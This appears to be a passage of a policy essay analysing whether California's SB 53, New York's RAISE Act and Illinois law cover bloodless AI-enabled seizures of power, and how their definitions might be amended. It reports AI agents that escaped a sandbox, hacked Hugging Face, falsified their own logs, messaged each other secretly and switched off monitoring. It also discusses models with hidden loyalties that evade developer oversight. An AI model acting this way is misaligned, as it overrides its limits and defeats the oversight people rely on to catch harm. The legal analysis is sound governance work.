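SB 1047 could also have covered some bloodless coups even without its closing clause, because one item in its definition included cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused at least $500 million of damage. That item applied if the model carried out the attack or gave "precise instructions" for it, so attacks directed by humans could still count.

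The item also wasn't limited to property damage, so lost output, which the present laws probably don't count, might have counted. California's economy produces about $4 trillion a year, or $500 million in a little over an hour. If plotters used a model's instructions to shut down the state's power grid or payment networks for a day, the lost business could have passed the threshold without anyone being hurt.

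The item would have done less to protect elections. The federal government has treated election systems as critical infrastructure since January 2017, but SB 1047's own definition covered only systems whose failure would seriously damage California's security, economy, public health or safety. Altering voter records does not obviously cause such damage, and restoring them would have cost far less than $500 million.

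### New York's wider list of crimes

The first version of the RAISE Act covered crimes throughout New York's penal law, so it would have included several that are missing from the present list and more typical of a takeover, such as bribing a state official, kidnapping, unlawful imprisonment and coercion.

New York's list would have left out many election crimes, because the state puts most of them in its Election Law. It would have covered a model that altered a voter roll, since tampering with computer data and tampering with public records are both penal law crimes, but probably not one that deceived voters about polling places. California has a similar division between its Penal Code and its Elections Code, so SB 1047's list had the same gap. Neither state's list named insurrection or seditious conspiracy, because those are federal crimes.

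The New York State Senate's 2025 text required that the model act with "no meaningful human intervention". The present text requires no meaningful "oversight, intervention, or supervision". If a plotter gives a model a broad goal and then watches it work without stepping in, the older text arguably covers what the model does, but the present text does not, because watching is a form of oversight.

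Even so, a bloodless coup would have qualified only if it caused a billion dollars in damage. When a person caused the harm, the developer was responsible under the 2025 text only if its activities were a substantial factor, reasonable precautions could have prevented or reduced the harm, and the person's conduct was "reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence" of those activities.

That last condition is much stricter than ordinary foreseeability because it requires the harm to be probable. A coup is hardly ever the probable consequence of releasing a general-purpose model, so the first RAISE Act would rarely have applied to a coup run by people, even with its long list of crimes. New York removed this protection for developers in 2026. They can still argue that someone else was responsible, but that is a weaker defense.

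### What SB 53 lost during the summer of 2025

The 8 July version, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection summarised it, covered harm arising from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". This wording would have resolved most of the difficulty with takeovers that happen in stages. A court would not have had to decide whether President Saied's year of decrees in Tunisia was one incident, because it easily fits "course of conduct".

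Even with these words, the definition would have covered a bloodless takeover only if it involved large-scale theft or destruction. Under the July wording, for example, a developer could not have objected that thefts like General Abacha's in Nigeria were separate incidents. But the model would still have had to commit the thefts with limited human intervention, and they would have had to total more than $1 billion.

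The July text also covered a model with the capacity to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack", whether or not a human oversaw the attack. The signed law covers a cyberattack only when no human meaningfully oversees it. This was probably the most important loss of coverage in SB 53's drafting for coups that people direct.

The July text would have covered an attack in which plotters used a model to help them shut down a capital's banks and telephone networks, causing $2 billion in property damage without hurting anyone. The signed text does not cover such an attack if the plotters supervise the model. The operative who alters voter records while approving each intrusion would also have met the July text's conduct requirement, but the harm would still have been far below the threshold.

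"Rights in money or property" is harder to judge. It could cover losses that leave ownership unchanged. If a new regime freezes its opponents' bank accounts, for example, they still own the money but can't use it. The phrase would also have strengthened the argument for counting unpaid government bonds and the lost pay of dismissed career officials. If those losses counted, a large purge or a debt default could have pushed the damage from a bloodless coup past $1 billion.

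But the phrase doesn't cover political rights, because a vote or an elected office is neither property nor a right in money or property. The loss of self-government would therefore still not have counted. The replacement, "damage to, or loss of, property", may be wider in one way, because it makes clear that theft counts even when the stolen goods are undamaged.

Legislators may not have intended any change. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection used the new wording in its September summary of the bill, but still wrote "rights in money or property" when it explained the definition later in the same document. Staff may have forgotten to update the passage, but they are unlikely to have thought the difference important.

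The committee's July amendments had already replaced that phrase, halved the casualty figure and removed "serious or violent felony", a category in California law that includes kidnapping and criminal threats. They kept "scheme, or course of conduct", so for part of the summer the bill combined the lower casualty figure with the wider incident wording. Under that version, the earlier example of six protests with ten serious injuries at each would have met the casualty threshold.

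### Which risks the law took up

After the veto, Newsom appointed a working group led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley. Its *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in June 2025, used three categories of risk from the International AI Safety Report, a survey by nearly 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

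- Malicious use means that people deliberately cause harm with a model, for example through cyberattacks, biological weapons or disinformation.
- Malfunction means that a model causes harm when people use it as intended. This includes false answers, bias and loss of control.
- Systemic risks come from society's wide use of and reliance on AI. Examples are job losses, market concentration and the failure of a model on which many services depend.

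SB 53's findings refer to catastrophic risks from "both malicious uses and malfunctions" and leave out systemic risks. The omission fits a definition based on a single incident, since systemic risks such as job losses and market concentration build up gradually. The matching finding in the New York State Senate's rewritten act refers only to "capabilities that pose catastrophic risks" and doesn't name any category of risk.

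These categories don't by themselves explain why seizures of power are missing, because someone who plans a coup with AI is a malicious user, just like someone who plans a biological attack. One possible explanation is that legislators saw concentrated power as a systemic risk, and it dropped out with the rest of that category. Staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection included under systemic risks the warning that people who control powerful systems could suppress dissent, along with market dominance and labour displacement.

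SB 53 took biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks from the committee's list of malicious uses, but it also left out manipulating public opinion through disinformation. The committee's examples of such manipulation included automated calls that imitated President Biden's voice in New Hampshire.

The working group also recommended that policymakers focus on "marginal risk", meaning risk beyond what people already accept from older technology such as search engines. The committee used this idea to justify the kinds of conduct in SB 53, reasoning that a frontier model can guide someone through making a pathogen, whereas a search engine can find a paper about it.

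Under the marginal-risk test, a model's general advice about coups adds little to what a library already offers. Using AI to replace the soldiers and officials who might refuse an order is different, because no earlier technology could do that on a large scale. The test would therefore support covering at least some seizures of power. The committee also asked whether there was evidence that a harm could occur, which is harder to show for AI-enabled coups because nobody has carried one out.

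### The reasons legislators and lobbyists gave

Newsom's veto message did not criticise SB 1047's definition of harm, at least in the long passages that the committee reproduced. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it applied strict standards to basic uses of a large model, whether or not the setting was risky. He came closest to addressing the definition when he demanded rules based on "empirical evidence and science". That standard favours harms with a track record, but he did not apply it to the comparable-severity clause.

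SB 53 never had such a clause in the versions the committee analysed, and neither analysis explains why. The clause would have burdened developers less in SB 53 than in SB 1047, because SB 53 required them to describe how they handled risk and did not forbid them to release a dangerous model.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called the July 2025 changes "clarifying, technical, and cleanup amendments", although they halved the casualty figure, and gave no further explanation. It did defend high thresholds in general, writing that they ensured the bill would capture "only the most dire situations".

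In September the committee reported that legislators had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". The changes it listed included "narrowing and refining various definitions" and excluding lawful activity of the federal government. No earlier text had excluded federal activity from the definition of harm, so this made self-coups harder to cover. The committee gave no specific reason for dropping "scheme, or course of conduct", or for covering cyberattacks only when they happen without human oversight.

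In their opposition letter, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet, complained about the focus on large companies, the treatment of firms that modify other firms' models, trade secrets, whistleblower rules and fines. They did not object to the definition of harm.

That is weak evidence of what they had wanted, because they wrote after the September amendments, thanked legislators for recent improvements, and may already have got the changes they asked for. They did criticise the bill's whistleblower standard, which protects reports of a "specific and substantial danger", for its "inherently subjective" terms. They would surely have said the same about a comparable-severity clause.

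Supporters of SB 53 did not press for a wider definition in their letters either. Anthropic described catastrophic risks as those that could contribute to "a mass casualty incident or substantial monetary damages". The Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, said the bill addressed hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. The definition most likely leaves out bloodless seizures of power because nobody in this debate was asking to include them. The paper on AI-enabled coups by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar had come out only in April 2025, a few months before these hearings.

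### New York and Illinois adopt California's wording

New York's reason for narrowing its definition is clearer. Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the condition that legislators would amend it to bring it closer to California's law, according to Wikipedia's *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* gives the same purpose for the amendments, which she signed on 27 March 2026. Both accounts are secondhand, but New York's new definition supports them because it matches California's almost word for word.

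New York took California's whole definition to match California, but that does not explain why the definition contains any particular phrase. New York's definition was not limited to a single incident until the state copied California's, and California's committee had never explained that limit.

Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which uses the same definition, including the limit to a single incident and the short list of crimes. It restored none of the wording that California and New York had dropped.

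## The duties that fall away, and the hack that fell below the thresholds

If a developer decides that a bloodless seizure of power is not a catastrophic risk, neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires it to do much about one, because nearly every duty in both laws depends on that term. The table shows what each duty would require of a developer whose model could help with a takeover but not with anything deadlier or more destructive.

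| Duty | Who has it | What the developer need not do about a bloodless seizure of power | What it must still do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier AI framework | Large developers | Test for the risk, reduce it or bring in outside assessors | Describe how it secures unreleased models |
| Transparency report | All frontier developers, with risk summaries from large ones only | Summarise anything it has learned about the risk | List the model's intended uses and general restrictions |
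| Regular summary of risk from internal use | Large developers | Tell the state whether its own staff could use the model to take power | Nothing |
| Incident report | All frontier developers | Report a takeover in which its model helped | Report a theft or loss of control that injures somebody |
| Ban on false statements | All frontier developers, with an extra rule for large ones | Be truthful about the risk | Be truthful about whether it follows its own framework, if it is large |
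| Whistleblower protection | Frontier developers in California | Protect staff who warn about the risk, under SB 53's own rules | Obey general whistleblower law |

### Frameworks and published reports

A large developer's framework must cover ten topics. Four refer directly to catastrophic risk: thresholds for dangerous capabilities, measures to reduce the danger, use of outside assessors, and management of risk from internal use. Most of the others support those four, for example by covering when the developer updates the document.

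Unlike California, New York requires the developer to describe all this "in detail," but neither state sets a standard the answers must meet. According to a California State Assembly staff analysis, SB 53 requires developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. A framework could therefore be complete without mentioning coups.

One of the ten topics the framework must cover could still help. The developer must describe how it protects unreleased models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, from "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". An employee who secretly trains a loyalty into an unreleased model is modifying its weights without permission, whatever the motive. Rules that limit and record who can retrain a model would make that harder, even if the company adopted them to prevent theft. They would do much less to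 stop a chief executive who can authorise the training.

A developer publishes a transparency report when it releases a new model or substantially changes an old one. The report must include the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on its use, so a company that forbids customers to use its model for election fraud has to list that rule. But the company doesn't need to have such a rule or check that it works. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. If a company's study found that its model could help with a bloodless coup, the company could leave the study out.

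Developers send the state the summary of internal-use risk every three months unless they follow another reasonable schedule. In California the developer picks that schedule and tells the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), but in New York the new AI office has to agree to it. Developers in California file through an online portal, which Cal OES describes in *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*.

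The gap in the definition matters most for this duty, because hidden loyalties and exclusive access both begin inside a company. Officials should learn from the summary whether a model might get around the company's own oversight, but the company need not tell them if three executives have sole use of a model far better at planning than anything available to the state.

The ban on false statements has the same gap. Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. Suppose a chief executive knowingly lies that auditors have checked a new model for secret loyalties. The lie would break this rule if the loyalties posed a catastrophic risk, as they might if a takeover was likely to turn violent. If they posed no such risk, the lie would break the rule only if the company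 was large and its framework had promised the audit.

### The four kinds of critical safety incident

California gives developers fifteen days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it. New York will give them seventy-two hours from when they conclude, or have good reason to believe, that one has happened. Both states require developers to warn the police or another suitable authority within twenty-four hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury.

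| Incident | What must have happened before a developer has to report it |
| --- | --- |
| Theft or tampering: someone gets access to the weights, changes them or takes them without permission | Death or bodily injury |
| A catastrophic risk materialises | Harm, which on the better reading means more than fifty casualties or more than $1 billion in property damage |
| Loss of control of a model | Death or bodily injury |
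| Deception: a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this | No harm, but the deception must show "materially increased catastrophic risk" |

The rules on theft and loss of control have a far lower threshold than the casualty test. One injury is enough, and it need not be serious. If plotters stole a model and used it in a coup that left one guard with a broken wrist, the developer would probably have to report the theft, although it might argue that the plotters, not the theft, caused the injury. If nobody was hurt, the developer would have nothing to report, even if it knew that its stolen model had planned the coup.

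Deception is the only kind of incident that doesn't require actual harm, and it is the most relevant to hidden loyalties. A model that conceals its loyalty from its developer's monitoring is deceiving the developer. But the developer must report the deception only if it shows an increase in catastrophic risk, so the casualty and property thresholds still apply to the harm that could result.

A company could argue that a model loyal to one executive increases only the risk of a bloodless takeover. But a model that can defeat its developer's monitoring for one purpose could do so for others, some of them deadly. This reply is convincing if the model deceives its monitors in many situations, but less convincing if its loyalty appears only when one person gives a particular signal.

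The deception also has to be "against the frontier developer". A model that misleads the army or an election office on the developer's orders does not qualify, and neither does one that openly obeys someone seizing power.

Members of the public can also report critical safety incidents. Both states' offices must review reports from developers but may choose whether to review those from the public. Both acts penalize only large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that failed to report an incident would break the law without facing a fine under it.

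### Whistleblowers

Sections 1107 and 1107.1 of California's Labor Code, which SB 53 added, protect employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A company may not punish them for warning the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague who can investigate. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated SB 53. A warning about a bloodless coup usually meets neither condition.

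The Labor Code's definitions are slightly broader than those for the reporting duties. They cover all foundation models, not only frontier ones, and they count a theft of weights even if it leads only to lost or damaged property, with no minimum amount. But the broader list of incidents affects only which employees are protected, not which dangers they can report.

Large developers must also give these employees a way to report concerns anonymously inside the company. The employee gets monthly updates, and officers and directors see the reports every quarter, except that an accused officer does not see the accusation. This process would suit an engineer who suspected the chief executive of building a loyal model, but the company has to offer it only for warnings about catastrophic risk or violations of SB 53.

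The New York State Senate's text of the rewritten RAISE Act has no section on whistleblowers.

### What other laws cover

California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, still applies to everyone who works for an AI company. It protects employees who report what they reasonably believe is a violation of state or federal law, or who refuse to take part in one. Section 740 of New York's Labor Law gives similar protection and also covers reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

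An engineer who discovered a plot to overthrow the government could rely on either law, since such plots are crimes. But the early steps of a plot are often legal. Giving a few senior people exclusive access to a powerful model is usually lawful, and so is training a model to speak well of its maker. An engineer who found either would struggle to name a law the company had broken.

Criminal law punishes the seizure of power itself. Federal law allows up to ten years in prison for insurrection and up to twenty for seditious conspiracy. Seditious conspiracy requires a plan to use force, so it fits a coup by soldiers better than a falsified vote count. Other federal laws cover election fraud, and both states have their own election crimes.

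Under these laws, the police can stop a plot early if they learn of it, because conspiracy is a crime before anyone acts. But the laws don't require an AI developer to ask in advance whether its model would help with a plot. A successful usurper may also control the prosecutors and the power to pardon.

Even a failed attempt to seize power can bring little punishment. A jury convicted Stewart Rhodes, founder of the Oath Keepers militia, of seditious conspiracy over the events of 6 January 2021, and a judge sentenced him to eighteen years in prison in May 2023. President Trump commuted the sentence twenty months later.

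The developer itself faces little risk of criminal liability, because an accomplice generally has to know about the crime and intend to help. The Supreme Court reasoned similarly in a civil case, Twitter v. Taamneh (2023), holding that social media companies had not aided an Islamic State attack merely by letting the group's supporters use their services. A developer that never looked into coups would be safer under this rule than one that found a specific plot and ignored it. SB 53 and the RAISE Act, by contrast, require large developers to look for the risks those laws cover.

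### Can a voluntary promise bind a developer?

A developer could add seizures of power to its framework without a change in the law. Both laws penalise a large developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework", with fines of up to $1 million per violation in California. It is unclear whether breaking a commitment about seizures of power would count, because both laws define a framework as protocols "to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks".

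The company would argue that a chapter on bloodless coups is not part of its framework in the legal sense, even if it appears in the same document. The state would argue that the framework is whatever the company publishes under that name, and that readers should not have to work out which chapters the company intends to follow. California could add that judges must read SB 53 liberally.

The company's argument is probably stronger for a chapter that deals only with bloodless coups, because the definition is explicit and courts are usually cautious about reading penalties broadly. It is much weaker if the promised measure also reduces a catastrophic risk. For example, a commitment to audit every model for hidden loyalties would probably be binding, because the audits also protect against models that evade their developer's control. A company that wanted to be bound could write its commitments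 this way.

A developer can change its framework at any time, including any binding promise in it, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within thirty days. If a chapter on coups isn't legally part of the framework, the developer could delete it without giving reasons.

In February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking the commitments in its safety framework, and therefore SB 53, by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. If a company and its critics can disagree about a risk that the law clearly covers, a promise about coups would be even harder to enforce.

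### What published frameworks include

The best-known frameworks from 2025, the year before SB 53 took effect, had no category for seizures of power. OpenAI's April 2025 version tracked only biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement capabilities. Google DeepMind's September 2025 version came closer by adding harmful manipulation, the use of a model to change people's beliefs and behaviour on a large scale in high-stakes settings. That could cover some election interference, but not a model that replaces officials or secretly obeys one person.

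The December 2023 version of OpenAI's framework also had a related category, persuasion. In April 2025 the company removed it, saying it would address the risk in other ways, such as through its ban on using its products for political campaigning. That move now has a legal effect, because under SB 53 a large developer can be penalized for breaking its framework but not for failing to enforce its ordinary terms of use.

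The April 2025 version defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Those figures are much higher than the two laws' thresholds, but "economic damage" is broader than damage to property. It would naturally include lost output, which is usually the largest cost of a coup. A bloodless coup in the United States could therefore count as severe harm under OpenAI's definition without meeting California's threshold, although OpenAI tracked no capability that would have led it to look for one.

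The constitution Anthropic published in January 2026, which sets out how its Claude models should behave, forbids them from helping anyone seize illegitimate and extreme control over society, the military or the economy. This commitment is close to what Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommended. But it is an instruction to a model, not a protocol for managing catastrophic risk, so SB 53 does not oblige Anthropic to test whether it works or to report when it fails.

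### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an online platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI disclosed the incident on 21 July. It was the first serious test of SB 53's reporting rules, and the state decided that the rules did not apply.

At a California State Assembly hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, said that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. A spokesperson for the agency later told the site that SB 53 does not require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident. In these remarks, neither Snow nor the spokesperson specified which requirement the hack failed to meet.

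KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* offers two explanations. The first is that developers must report only incidents that injure or kill someone or cause catastrophic harm. This is true of three of the four kinds of incident. Nobody reported any injuries, which rules out the theft and loss-of-control kinds, and the damage was too small for a catastrophic risk to have materialised.

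SB 53's exclusion for safety evaluations applies only to deception that a test is designed to elicit. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, not whether they would deceive the company, so the other explanation, that SB 53 excludes this type of evaluation, goes too far.

Whether the hack should have counted as deception is a closer question than the state's answer suggests. In late August, after Snow had testified, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published its finding that the agents had falsified parts of their own activity logs and left each other secret messages. Falsifying logs looks very much like a deceptive technique for defeating a developer's monitoring.

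The remaining issue would be whether the deception showed "materially increased catastrophic risk". A supporter of reporting would argue that agents able to hide their activity and attack one company could attack a hospital or a power grid. OpenAI could reply that the agents were trying to cheat on a test and showed no sign of intending anything deadly. The supporter seems to have the better argument, because the definition covers what a model might do, and these agents attacked an outside company and no one at OpenAI noticed for days.

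A later discovery fits the rule on deception even better. In October, OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally could suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). The agents were doing real work rather than being tested, so the exclusion would be hard to invoke. Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI reported this to the state, because such reports are exempt from California's public records law.

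New York's office will soon have to interpret the same four kinds of incident, so California's narrow reading could spread. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argues more generally that California's choices in implementing SB 53 will affect AI governance elsewhere.

### How far below the thresholds it fell

Neither company appears to have published an estimate of what the break-in cost Hugging Face. The closest figure is for OpenAI's own investigation, in which AI agents searched more than seven billion logs. Fortune (2026) reported in August that experts put the computing cost at between $4 million and $15 million, and probably about $7 million. Even the top estimate is 1.5% of the property threshold, and money spent on an investigation probably isn't damage to property.

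Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power so that the platform's users could build cyber defences, according to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*. The figure therefore doesn't measure the loss from the hack, and even if a court treated it as the loss, it would be a tenth of the threshold.

The break-in probably met the rest of the definition. The agents carried out an unsupervised cyberattack and evaded their developer's control, all within about two and a half days. Only the outcome test kept it from being a materialised catastrophic risk.

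This is strong evidence that the property threshold is too high to catch most cyberattacks, even unusually alarming ones. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes soon afterwards, and those did not trigger the law either, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, told the August hearing it was "no secret" that no company had met the reporting thresholds when SB 53 passed. OpenAI has since asked for the law to require monitoring of models in development. Senator Wiener believes his vetoed SB 1047 would have covered the hack.

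The break-in is much weaker evidence about coups. Nobody directed the agents towards a political goal, and their conduct was the kind the definition lists. A coup run by people usually does not meet the definition's conduct requirement or its harm threshold, and the Hugging Face case did not test the conduct requirement.

The break-in also fell outside only one of the duties, the duty to report incidents. OpenAI still had to assess the risk that another escape might cause a catastrophe, and its framework still had to cover the security of its models and their internal use. The laws therefore require a developer to assess the risk of a runaway model even when a particular incident is too small to report. They usually require neither risk assessment nor reporting for a bloodless coup.

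### The attorney general's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court over the break-in. The title page of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two laws but not SB 53. One is the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The other is a section of the Civil Code that lets public officials act against a public nuisance, roughly an activity that harms a whole community.

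The state alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and misled the public about its safeguards. The attorney general calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". Lecher (2026) reports in *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* that the state wants civil penalties and a court order changing how the company works. Boone adds that it also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices.

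OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singles out one company for a problem every major AI laboratory has found. OpenAI says it has since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

SB 53 leaves room for such a case because its closing provisions, which AGORA reproduces, preserve duties under other laws. The RAISE Act has a similar section. The lawsuit also shows how much the state had not learned through incident reports. According to the complaint, OpenAI told the attorney general's office only recently that it had lost control of its agents more than eighty times during testing. The state says it sent subpoenas and got back mostly public information, along with redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

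The Unfair Competition Law could also apply to some companies whose models helped with a bloodless coup. It has no casualty or dollar threshold, so a developer that falsely advertised its audits for secret loyalties could face a claim even though SB 53's ban on false statements did not apply. But the claim would require the company to have said something misleading or broken another law. A developer that had never considered coups, and had never claimed to, would be harder to sue.

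A nuisance claim would be harder. California's Civil Code defines a nuisance mainly as harm to health, offence to the senses, or interference with the use of property. Hacking a website plausibly fits this definition, though awkwardly, because the owner loses free use of the site. The loss of an elected government fits the definition no better than it fits the property test.

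## Ways to write non-physical harm into the definition

California's lawsuit against OpenAI relies on laws about business practices and nuisance, which would cover a bloodless seizure of power only by chance. A legislature that wanted developers to look for this risk in advance would have to change the definition of catastrophic risk or add to the incidents that developers must report. There are at least five ways to do this, each of which misses some takeovers or covers some lawful political activity.

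OpenAI's August 2026 request to California concerns hacking, and the proposed second New York act concerns audits and computing power. Neither of these prominent proposals for changing the laws addresses seizures of power without bloodshed. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommended that developers forbid help with coups, but their paper predates both states' present definitions, so it contains no amendment to them. The clauses marked as illustrations below are hypothetical.

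Good wording would cover the three hypothetical takeovers: the president who stays in office with the help of AI systems (case A), the insider whose secretly loyal model takes over federal agencies (case B), and the operative whose agents alter voter records (case C). It would also exclude lawful politics, so each clause is tested against two lawful events too.

- **Emergency.** After a flood and several nights of looting, a governor declares an emergency, imposes a curfew and postpones a local election by two weeks. AI systems draft the orders and schedule the police. Opponents call it a power grab and sue, but the courts uphold it. The postponement is realistic, since New York stopped its primary on 11 September 2001 and held it two weeks later.
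- **Campaign.** A candidate for governor has five human staff. AI agents write the speeches, choose which voters to contact and talk to them by phone. The candidate wins without breaking any election law.

### Naming the takeover as an outcome

The most direct change is to add a third outcome beside casualties and property.

> *Illustration:* or the taking or keeping of control of a branch of the federal government or of a state government by unlawful means, if the attempt would have failed without those means

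A developer would then assess takeovers in the same way as mass casualties, and nobody would have to put a price on an election.

The African Charter on Democracy, Elections and Governance, which the African Union adopted in 2007, is a model from international law. It lists five kinds of unconstitutional change of government, including coups against elected governments and an incumbent's refusal to hand over power after losing a free and fair election. The second of these is almost exactly case A. The list also includes constitutional amendments that infringe the principles of democratic change of government. This item is much broader, because an amendment can follow every legal step and still entrench a ruler. A state that copied it would be asking AI companies to judge whether a lawful amendment was democratic, so the illustration requires unlawful means.

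Adding a new outcome to the definition is not enough to cover takeovers that people direct, because the definition would still require listed conduct. The obvious template for a new item is the one on weapons, which covers "expert-level assistance" even when a person directs every step. That wording suits help with planning a coup, but not the replacement of officials. In case A, the systems process forms and payments in place of people who would have refused, and none of that work is expert. The new item would need to cover both kinds of help.

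> *Illustration:* providing expert-level assistance in such an attempt, or doing the work of officials or soldiers in carrying it out, whether or not a human oversees the model

With both clauses in place, cases A and B meet the definition. Case C depends on the office at stake. If altered registrations decide a governor's race, the winner gains control of a branch of state government, but winning one legislative seat usually doesn't give anyone that control. Legislators could extend the clause to every elected office, but developers would then have to assess fraud in school board elections as a catastrophic risk.

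The hardest word in the clause to apply is "unlawful". The emergency is lawful, but the developer has to judge the risk before any court has ruled. A nervous company might treat every emergency order as a possible takeover, while a complacent one might believe whatever officeholders say.

A similar American rule has a discouraging record. Congress bars most aid to a government after a military coup against an elected leader. When Egypt's army removed President Mohamed Morsi in July 2013, the Obama administration concluded that the law did not require it to decide whether a coup had occurred, and it never made that decision. Officials had strategic reasons to avoid the question, and a developer with a large government contract would have commercial reasons to avoid a similar one.

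The final condition, that the attempt would have failed without the unlawful means, protects the campaign. Without it, if one of the campaign's AI-generated advertisements lacked a label that state law required, a critic could say that the candidate had taken control of a branch of government by unlawful means.

Even good wording might not change what developers do, because the risk must still be material. In the earlier illustration, the assumed chance that someone would rely on a model in a coup attempt within a year was 1 in 1,000, and it fell to about 1 in 9,000 when only coups with more than fifty deaths counted. In the Cline Center's global data, 472 of the 880 attempts that went ahead succeeded, or 54%. If every successful coup counted, the chance would be about 1 in 1,900, nearly five times higher than with the death threshold. A company could still call that immaterial and leave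 coups out of its framework. Legislators could reduce the problem by counting attempts, or by requiring every large developer to assess the outcome however unlikely it looks.

#### A federal bill that named overthrow

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a federal bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced on 3 September 2026, came close to naming a takeover. Their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed to ban any system able to bring about the disempowerment of humanity, "including by overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government". The press release from Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence and Temporarily Pause*, referred to "the capacity to overthrow human governments".

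They introduced the bill on 23 September. Press accounts of that version, such as *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), describe a ban on systems able to plan and carry out the "destruction or disempowerment of humanity" and do not mention the US government. Under that wording, a coup in one country would probably not count, since most of humanity would have as much power as before. The bill also bans systems that outperform people in most domains, regardless of how they are used.

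The September summary's wording is too broad. "Undermining" a government could describe a leak, a strike or a hostile newspaper, and the campaign's agents would come under suspicion if they persuaded voters to distrust Congress.

Both versions depend on what a system can do, which avoids the single-incident problem but makes the wording of the capability very important. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI for what tomorrow’s AI* (2026) criticises the Sanders bill for also banning any system with a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence, such as the capacity to automate AI research, which the sponsors themselves attribute to existing models. This is a good objection to a ban with penalties of up to twenty years in prison. It would matter less in California, where a finding that a model has a dangerous capability leads to assessment and disclosure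 and does not make the model illegal. The bill is unlikely to pass soon, given the "long odds" that Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) gives it in a Republican Congress.

### Grading damage to institutions

Legislators could instead count damage to democratic institutions above a certain grade, as they count deaths above fifty.

> *Illustration:* or damage to democratic institutions that the state's published scale grades as serious or worse

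Some governments already grade this kind of harm for emergency planning. The Dutch national risk assessment scores scenarios such as floods and cyberattacks on several criteria, including damage to the democratic system, meaning its institutions and the rights and values in the constitution. Assessors consider which functions suffer, such as political representation, public administration and constitutional freedoms, and for how long. They grade the damage from A (limited) to E (catastrophic), the same scale they use for deaths and costs, so readers can compare harm to a parliament with harm from a flood. Norway's planners also treat democratic values and the capacity to govern as things a crisis can harm.

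The United Kingdom also scores its national risks on five levels, but it has no separate criterion for democracy. It assesses welfare, public behaviour, essential services, the economy, the environment, security and international relations. A bloodless coup would have to score through its effects on those, for example through public outrage or the failure of government services. That would work for case A, but case C would score very low while the fraud stayed secret, because the public would not know about it and so would not be outraged.

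| Dutch grade | Deaths | Cost | UK level | Deaths | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, limited | Fewer than 10 | Under €50 million | 1, minor | 1 to 8 | Millions of pounds |
| B, substantial | 10 to 100 | €50 million to €500 million | 2, limited | 9 to 40 | Tens of millions |
| C, serious | 100 to 1,000 | €500 million to €5 billion | 3, moderate | 41 to 200 | Hundreds of millions |
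| D, very serious | 1,000 to 10,000 | €5 billion to €50 billion | 4, significant | 201 to 1,000 | Billions |
| E, catastrophic | More than 10,000 | More than €50 billion | 5, catastrophic | More than 1,000 | Tens of billions |

The table helps set the threshold. Fifty-one deaths are a grade B event in the Netherlands, and a loss of slightly more than a billion dollars is grade C. In Britain both are level 3, which planners there call moderate. The harms that California and New York call catastrophic are therefore in the middle of both scales. A matching threshold for democratic harm would be Dutch grade B or C, which is much less severe than the permanent end of elections.

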